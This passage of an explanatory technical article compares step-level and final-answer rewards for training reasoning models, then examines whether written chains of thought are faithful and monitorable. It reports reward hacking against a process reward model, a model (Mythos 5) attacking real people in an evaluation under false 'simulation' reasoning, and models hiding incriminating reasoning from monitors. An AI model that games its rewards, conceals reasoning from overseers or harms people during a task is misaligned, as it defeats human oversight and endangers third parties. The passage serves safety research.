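Finally, the data is fixed, whereas in most reinforcement learning the model keeps writing new solutions. A follow-up, *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025), covers this case and gives an algorithm that learns efficiently from outcomes in a broad class of problems. But it also constructs two-step problems where, if the reward depends on d features, the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with d for outcome rewards, compared with roughly d² for step rewards. It also shows that the obvious procedure of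 fitting step rewards first and then training on them can get the learner stuck, so that it never collects the data it needs.

Jia and colleagues conclude that any observed advantage of process supervision probably comes from limitations of current algorithms, since the outcomes already contain the necessary information. Even if that is right, process supervision may still be useful to developers, because they have to work with current algorithms.

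Another of their theorems is more directly useful in practice because it concerns rewards calculated by counting successes. Suppose the model used to finish solutions always begins with step L, then succeeds 60% of the time whatever it does next. If it is given step R instead, it succeeds only 10% of the time because it usually misses a continuation that always works. The best plan is R followed by that continuation.

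| Plan | Sum of success rates | Sum of changes in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| L, then any step | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| R, then the right continuation | 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1 | −0.5 + 0.9 = 0.4 |

A model will learn the worse plan if it is rewarded with the success rate after each step, but the better one if it is rewarded with the change in that rate (the *advantage*), because the changes add up to the final success rate minus the starting one. Jia and colleagues prove that rewarding the advantage always preserves the best plan, while rewarding the rate itself can lose at least a third of the maximum reward.

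### Why final answers became the usual reward

*Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey of AI agents, attributes the spread of outcome rewards to their low cost and high reliability. During DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training, a program compared the model's final answer with a reference or ran its code on test cases. The model earned one reward for being right and another for putting its reasoning and answer between the required markers, but neither reward depended on what the reasoning said.

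The training method was *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). The model writes a group of solutions to each problem, 16 in this case, and the procedure compares each solution's reward with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 answers are right and each right answer earns 1, the right solutions have an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Training then makes every token in the right solutions more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely. It reinforces a lucky sign error in a right solution as much as the correct algebra around it.

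DeepSeek's report says the team avoided learned reward models for reasoning, both ORMs and PRMs, because it had seen models exploit them in large-scale training. Retraining the reward models would also have taken a lot of computing power and complicated the process. The team had tried PRMs early in the project. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's history from the report, adds that the team dropped them partly because it is hard to define a small step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct.

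DeepSeek used learned reward models for helpfulness and safety, where no program can check the answer. The last stage of training for DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, used preference-based rewards for only the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because the model could learn to exploit them if trained on them for longer.

Rewarding only final answers made R1-Zero's reasoning hard to follow, and it sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For R1, the team added a reward for the share of words in the right language, which slightly lowered performance. This reward applies to the reasoning text and needs no learned judge, since a program can count the words, but it doesn't measure whether the reasoning is sound.

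### Training against a learned scorer

DeepSeek feared *reward hacking*, in which a model learns to earn a high reward in a way that the developer didn't intend. The risk is much greater when a PRM's scores are used to train a model than when they are used to select among its solutions. Suppose a PRM wrongly gives high scores to a phrase that occurs in one wrong solution in 10,000. If the PRM chooses among 100 solutions, the phrase will appear in the set about 1% of the time. If its scores are used as rewards, training reinforces the phrase each time it appears, until most solutions may contain it.

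Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) show this in *VeriGate*. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with a reward equal to the product of the step scores from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The step scores rose quickly while the share of right answers stayed almost flat. On GSM8K, the trained model got 31.2% right, compared with 71.1% for one trained on final answers. On 500 MATH problems, the figures were 14.2% and 39.8%. In one solution that exploited the scoring, the model restates the problem as a numbered step, uses a tidy format and ends with a wrong ratio of areas.

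The exploited model's solutions averaged 0.508 on the PRM it had trained against but 0.033 on a second PRM that was not used in training.

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B ranked the human-labelled steps of ProcessBench well in Agnihotri and Kapoor's tests. But all such tests use solutions that weren't written to score highly with the verifier. A high score on ProcessBench shows that a PRM can judge ordinary solutions, and it provides little evidence about how reliable the PRM will be once a model is trained to maximize its scores.

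Problem difficulty also matters. Agrawal and colleagues found that the PRM's scores matched correctness reasonably well on MATH problems but much less well on harder collections, where many correct solutions scored low. The size of the trained model may matter too. When they repeated the experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy over six benchmarks was only about one percentage point lower than with final-answer rewards.

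### Using step scores only when the answers give no signal

Step scores could fix a weakness in GRPO. If all the solutions in a group are wrong, every reward equals the group average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards. For a problem that the model solves 1% of the time, all 16 solutions in a group of 16 are wrong 85% of the time. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct produced no right answers for 45.6% of MATH problems at the start of training, and for 39.9% after one pass through the data. On a harder collection, DAPO-MATH, the figures were 82.9% and 78.2%.

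VeriGate uses the PRM only when every answer in a group is wrong. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, training proceeds as in ordinary GRPO. In the all-wrong groups, each step's reward is the sum of the PRM's scores for that step and all later ones. A solution with step scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 would have rewards of 1.9, 1.0 and 0.2. The method then compares these sums with the group's average, so a trick that raised every sum by the same amount would gain the model nothing. A trick that raised every step's score could still help the model, because it would raise the sums for early steps more than those for late ones.

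These are average accuracies over the six benchmarks for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, calculated from the results for each one:

| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Final answers (GRPO) | 24.8% |
| Final answers (Dr. GRPO, a corrected version) | 26.6% |
| Product of PRM scores, for every group | 10.0% |
| Product of PRM scores, only for all-wrong groups | 26.7% |
| VeriGate's step rewards, for every group | 21.7% |
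| VeriGate | 27.8% |

Most of the improvement comes from restricting when the PRM is used. With that restriction alone, the result for the crude product of scores rises from 10.0% to 26.7%. VeriGate's more careful step rewards add about one point.

Agrawal and colleagues report average gains over GRPO of about 20% for the smaller model and about 12% for the larger one. These are averages of relative gains, in which one extra right answer on the 30 AIME problems counts as a 50% improvement. Average accuracy rose by 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points, respectively. The gain over Dr. GRPO was 1.2 points, although Dr. GRPO did better on MATH.

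The evidence that VeriGate improves the reasoning itself is weaker. Its solutions scored 0.142 on the independent PRM, compared with 0.033 for those of the exploited model. But the two models earned nearly the same reward for final answers, and no human checked the steps.

Adding up future scores may also favour long solutions. Seven mediocre steps scoring 0.5 each give the first step a reward of 3.5, while three good steps scoring 0.9 each give it 2.7. Comparing rewards within the group doesn't remove that difference. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), which compares step and outcome rewards in small models, warns that step feedback can produce overlong reasoning unless the developer combines it with constraints on the whole solution.

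### Rewarding claims that a program can check

A developer doesn't need a learned scorer if a program can check the steps. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, tested this in chess, where a strong engine can evaluate any position. They call the method *verifiable process supervision* (VPS).

They first trained a model on 10,000 synthetic analyses in a fixed format. Each analysis covers three candidate moves and states, for example, whether a move captures a piece, how play might continue and how likely the player is to win. Because the format is fixed, a program can find every claim by its position in the text and check it against the rules or the engine's evaluation. During reinforcement learning, the model was rewarded for choosing the best move, keeping to the format and making accurate claims. The reward weights shifted towards the kinds of claim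 it still got wrong, so it couldn't get most of the reward by stating easy facts about captures.

Here are the results for Qwen3-8B. The win-rate error is the average gap between the model's stated chance of winning and the engine's. Consistency is how often the model picks the move it rated highest.

| Training | Best move found | Win-rate error | Continuation moves that match the engine's | Consistency |
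|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed format only | 21.2% | 0.310 | 32.3% | 96.1% |
| Then rewards for the move only | 53.4% | 0.452 | 18.3% | 72.1% |
| Then VPS | 53.6% | 0.218 | 37.6% | 97.8% |

When only the move was rewarded, the model's accuracy more than doubled, but its analysis became worse than before. In over a quarter of positions, the model recommended a move other than the one it had rated best. VPS reached the same accuracy with much better analysis. Kim and colleagues report the same pattern on GSM8K, where outcome rewards improved answers but damaged the intermediate arithmetic, while VPS kept the improvement in answers without damaging the arithmetic.

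This agrees with what Uesato and colleagues found on school problems four years earlier, where rewarding steps led to about as many right answers as rewarding final answers, with far fewer errors in the steps. The clearest gains in answer accuracy come from Lightman and colleagues' selection among many solutions and, on a smaller scale, from VeriGate's use of step scores on problems where final answers provide no signal.

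Some tasks may need only a little step reward. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) trained models on artificial logic problems and varied how much of the reward depended on matching a reference derivation. When none of it did, reinforcement learning made the models worse at abductive problems, which involve inferring an explanation for given observations. Basing 20% of the reward on the match was enough to recover the lost performance.

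Both experiments had an unusual advantage because a program already had the correct steps. Pronesti and colleagues' rule-based rewards also depend on structured tasks. For a legal argument or a medical explanation, a developer would have to go back to a learned scorer, and the model might learn to write steps that score well even when they are wrong.

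## Are the written steps the ones that produced the answer?

Suppose a model saw the fraction problem so often in training that it can produce 14 from the question alone. If a user asks it to show its work, it writes five correct lines of algebra. A step-level check rightly passes those lines, but the model didn't need them to get the answer.

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which the written steps reflect the computation that produced the answer. A chain can be faithful without being sound, or sound without being faithful:

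| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | The model works through the algebra and gets 14 | The model remembers 14 and writes correct algebra to go with it |
| Unsound | The model forgets to multiply the 7, and for that reason gets 7 | The model takes 5 from a user's suggestion and writes a wrong equation that leads there |

(Pham and colleagues' benchmark GRACE uses "unfaithful" in another sense, for a step that the supplied text doesn't support.)

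A sound proof, in which every line follows from its premises, establishes the theorem even if the model guessed the result first and found the argument afterwards. Someone who wants to know why a model acted as it did also needs the written steps to be faithful, meaning that they are the steps that produced the answer.

An incident in July 2026 illustrates the difference. During a cybersecurity evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's model Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (one that reaches victims through software they rely on) against real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues later re-created the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations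 where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

A step-level check could reject the claim "these people are simulated" because it doesn't follow, but it couldn't determine whether the model attacked because of that claim or would have attacked anyway. The model's answers to direct questions make the latter more plausible, but they don't prove it.

### Planting a hint

Nobody can directly compare a model's true reasoning with its written steps, so researchers look for indirect signs of a mismatch. In one kind of test, introduced by Turpin and colleagues in 2023, researchers add something to the prompt that pushes the model towards a particular answer, then check whether the steps mention it. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) recount in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* that Turpin's team found models wrote reasoning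 to justify answers biased against certain demographic groups, without mentioning the bias.

In the fraction problem, the user might add, "I think the numerator is 5, but I'm curious what you think." The researcher asks each question with and without such a hint, and counts only the cases where the hint changed the answer. Suppose it changes 40 answers out of 100, and 12 of those 40 chains mention the user's suggestion, a mention rate of 30%. The other 28 chains give reasons for the answer but don't mention the hint, which the researcher knows affected it.

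Radhakrishnan and colleagues added a suggested answer, always a wrong one, to multiple-choice questions. Accuracy with an ordinary chain of thought fell by 21.3 percentage points, and they never saw the model mention the suggestion in its reasoning.

Reasoning models seem to do better on some versions of this test, but not well. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study that found QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training. That study used only hints about the user's opinion and one set of questions. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites 2025 work by Chen and colleagues, which found that reasoning models rarely acknowledged the planted hints that influenced them. Both findings can be right, since reasoning models can mention hints much more often than other models and still leave most of them out.

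The same paper describes a 2026 experiment in which Mirtaheri and Belkin trained *probes*, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to predict whether the model would use a planted hint. Probes applied before the model had written any reasoning predicted this as well as a language model that read the whole chain. Probes applied after the reasoning predicted it better than that language model did. So the model's internal state can already contain information about the hint's influence when step 1 begins.

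A hint test covers only the influence that the researcher planted. A model that always mentions a user's suggestion might still not say when it relied on a memorised answer, and the test would miss this because the researcher didn't plant that answer.

### Cutting the chain short

A second group of tests measures how changing the reasoning affects the answer. Lanham and colleagues introduced several in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). The simplest cuts the chain off partway and makes the model answer immediately. If the model gives the same answer, it probably didn't need the missing steps.

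*LIFT* (2025) turns this into a score for each step. If q is the question, a is the answer and r₁ to rₙ are the steps, the score of step i is

sᵢ = log p(a | q, r₁, …, rₙ) − log p(a | q, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁)

The first term is the log-probability of the answer after the full chain, and the second is its log-probability when step i and everything after it are missing. Here are invented figures for two models that both write the correct five-step chain for the fraction problem:

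| | Model that needs the working | Model that remembers the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of 14 from the question alone | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Probability of 14 after steps 1 to 3 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| Probability of 14 after all five steps | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Score of step 1 | 2.99 | 0.10 |
| Score of step 4 | 0.91 | 0.04 |

The two chains are identical, so any check of soundness would give them the same result. But the scores show that the second model hardly used its chain.

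A low score late in a chain is less suspicious, because the earlier steps may have already determined the answer. If the first model added a sixth step to confirm that 14/35 is 2/5, that step would score close to zero even though the written steps had produced the answer.

### Corrupting a step

Researchers can also put a mistake in the chain without shortening it. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) makes two changes to chains of thought in several languages. In the first, a language model replaces one word of the chain with its opposite. In the second, it paraphrases the first three-quarters of the chain, and the model under test continues from there.

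| Change | Median similarity to the original chain | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| One word replaced with its opposite | at least 0.99 | 8% |
| First three-quarters paraphrased | 0.68 to 0.82, depending on the language | 16% |

A model may use its written reasoning and still give the same answer after that reasoning is altered. If someone changes "7 less than" to "7 more than" in the fraction problem, the model may check the line against the question and correct the error. The altered word may also have had no bearing on the answer. The 92% of answers that stayed the same after a one-word change therefore include cases where the model ignored the step, cases where it corrected the step and cases where the edit was harmless, and the test can't separate them.

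The paraphrase was originally meant to detect whether a model hides information in its exact choice of words, since rewording the chain would destroy that information and make the answer worse. Lanham and colleagues saw little sign of such hiding in 2023. *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models* (2025) reports that two models that answer questions about sound gave nearly the same answers after a paraphrase. *The Reliance Hypothesis* doesn't treat its 16% as evidence of hidden information, because its paraphrases changed so much of the text that they probably changed the meaning too.

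The two audio models also depended heavily on their steps. Their answers changed significantly more often when the researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted logical errors or replaced it with meaningless text. Results from one kind of model or task therefore don't carry over to another. In *The Reliance Hypothesis*, both changes affected more answers to knowledge questions when the language had less available text. A plausible explanation is that a model relies more on its written reasoning when it knows less.

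*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) corrupts parts of a reasoning chain to find where a change has the most influence, and tracks the model's internal states. Like many such tests, it uses only chains with correct final answers, so it doesn't cover chains that end in wrong answers, which a user might most want explained.

### Writing the step again

A corrupted step is text that the model didn't write and perhaps never would have, so the model's reaction to it may not be typical. *Resampling* avoids this by having the model write the step again.

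Suppose we cut the correct chain for the fraction problem just before step 4, 5x = 6x − 14, and have the model finish the solution 100 times. It gets 14 in 60 attempts and 7 in the other 40, where it fails to multiply the 7. We then restore step 4 and have the model finish another 100 times, and it gets 14 in 98 attempts. Writing step 4 raised the chance of 14 by 38 percentage points. If both figures had been 98, the step would have made no difference to the answer.

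Developers use a similar method to label steps for a process reward model (PRM) when they count successful attempts, but here the change in the success rate matters, not the rate itself.

In the paraphrase test in *The Reliance Hypothesis*, the model under test regenerates only the last quarter of its chain. Another model supplies the first three-quarters, and the model under test continues from there once, always choosing its most likely next token. The 16% therefore combines the effects of the new wording and the new ending.

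Resampling can also miss a step that the answer depended on. If the model would write the same equation one line later, removing it once changes few final answers.

### Answering sub-questions in separate contexts

Radhakrishnan and colleagues tried to make reasoning more faithful by changing how the model produces it. Their method, *factored decomposition*, is a form of splitting a task into sub-tasks:

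1. The model reads the question and lists simpler sub-questions.
2. Separate calls answer the sub-questions, and each call sees only its own sub-question.
3. The model updates the list, inserting answers into sub-questions that depend on them, and repeats the process until it has what it needs.
4. A final call receives the original question with all the sub-questions and answers, and chooses an answer.

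One of their questions is whether The Shins formed before Paramore. The sub-questions are when each band formed, and the answers are 1996 and 2004. If the user had added "I think the answer is no", the calls that supply the dates wouldn't include it, so it couldn't influence them. The suggestion can still affect the first call, which produces the sub-questions, and the last, which may give an answer that doesn't follow from the dates.

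They compared this with an ordinary chain of thought and with an intermediate method, in which the model writes sub-questions and answers in one continuous text. They tested one model, trained from the same base as Claude 1.3, on 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four collections.

| Measure | Chain of thought | Sub-questions in one context | Sub-questions in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
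| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers that changed after a corrupted step | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Loss of accuracy when the user suggests a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

With separate contexts, the model's answers depended more on the written steps and less on the user's opinion. Its accuracy fell by 4.2 points but stayed slightly above the 79.7% it reached with worked examples and no reasoning.

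The middle column helps explain why. Most of the increased sensitivity to corrupted steps came from the question-and-answer format alone, perhaps because it makes clear how each answer feeds into the next. But a suggested answer reduced accuracy more with this format than with an ordinary chain of thought. The loss shrank only when each sub-question had its own context.

However, the accuracy of all three methods changed by less than 3 points under another bias, in which the correct choice in every worked example was "A".

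Separation had its own problems. The model sometimes wrote sub-questions that made no sense without the original question. Occasionally the sub-answers supported more than one choice and the model picked the right one without explaining how, so the written steps again omitted whatever decided the answer.

These results come from a single 2023 model. Developers have since trained models to produce far longer reasoning, which could change both the loss of accuracy and the gain in faithfulness. Meyerson and colleagues' million-move run and Zhang and colleagues' recursive calls are among the more recent systems that also use separate contexts, but those experiments measured whether the results were correct, not whether the steps were faithful.

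### Can a monitor still learn enough from the text?

Developers also have other models read the chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines *monitorability* as the degree to which we can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. This is a lower standard than full faithfulness, because a chain can omit most of the computation and still contain a sentence that reveals a bad plan.

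*Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper by OpenAI researchers, scores monitorability by multiplying the share of bad runs that a monitor flags by the share of harmless runs it passes. A monitor that flags 90% of bad runs and passes 80% of harmless ones scores 0.72, while one that flags every run scores zero.

In July 2025, around forty researchers from several organisations jointly published *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Mikulik and colleagues, 2025). They called monitoring a model's written reasoning imperfect but promising, warned that it might be fragile, and recommended it alongside other safety methods. That December, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) described such monitoring as potentially far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s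 good* presented the models' poor control over their reasoning text as reassuring.

Monitorability had declined by September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. OpenAI adds that its findings about evading monitors come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade them, and that Astra violated safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. It found no evidence of reasoning hidden inside ordinary-looking text. But the more detailed model card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, also reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models.

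A public dispute about Astra followed, and TNW (2026) pointed out that people who wrote the 2025 position paper were on both sides. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability". *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Pachocki and colleagues, 2026), published in November, found that models do more reasoning without writing it down as they get better at predicting text, and after some changes to their architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase models' control over what they write. The researchers acknowledge that their measures are indirect, but they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor by reading their written reasoning.

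In December, AISI reported similar trends from its own testing. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, conclude that many of the properties behind monitorability are weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Astra can solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing any working, compared with about 6 minutes for the previous best. Google DeepMind has also acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its earlier models.

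The 40-minute figure affects how to interpret the earlier tests. The fraction problem takes a student a minute or two, so a model like Astra can presumably solve it without writing anything. Its five lines of algebra may therefore not be the steps that produced its answer. Longer problems may still require written intermediate results, because a transformer does a limited amount of computation per token.

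### Keeping the reasoning out of the grader's view

Training a model against a monitor of its reasoning can make the reasoning less informative, just as a model trained on a PRM's scores can learn to write steps that merely score well. Some developers therefore hide the chain of thought from the grader and reward only the output that follows.

This practice conflicts with step-level rewards, which require a grader to read the steps. A developer could avoid the conflict by leaving the chain of thought ungraded and rewarding the steps of a separate solution that the model writes for the reader. That solution could be sound but would provide little evidence of how the model reached its answer.

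The separation can also fail by accident. OpenAI investigated a case in which its training had unintentionally graded chains of thought, and concluded that this probably had not substantially affected monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* found the evidence reassuring but incomplete. The evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that the reviewer would otherwise have had about the incident.

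### How much weight should the reasoning carry?

According to 凤凰网科技, AISI still considers monitoring models' reasoning useful for catching misbehaviour, especially when the misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. Recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but they have difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words, and AISI has no figures on how often models omit content this way in ordinary use. OpenAI still monitors Astra's use of tools as an additional layer of protection.

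The case against relying on it alone is that these limits are changing. AISI sees no sign that the trends will reverse by themselves, and OpenAI says its results show a need for ways to audit models beyond their chain of thought. Second-hand reports also describe worse behaviour in unreleased models. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* relays an Axios article in which unnamed sources describe misleading explanations written to satisfy human monitors. This is weak evidence because it lacks model names and test details.

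A lower detection rate mainly makes a clean result less reassuring. Suppose 1% of runs involve misbehaviour, the reasoning reveals it in 80% of those runs, and harmless runs never raise an alarm. After a clean result, the chance of misbehaviour falls from 1% to 0.2%. If the reasoning reveals misbehaviour only 40% of the time, the chance falls only to 0.6%. An openly stated bad plan would be an equally good reason to stop the model in either case, but a developer with the weaker monitor would need other evidence, such as a check of the model's actions, before relying on a clean result.
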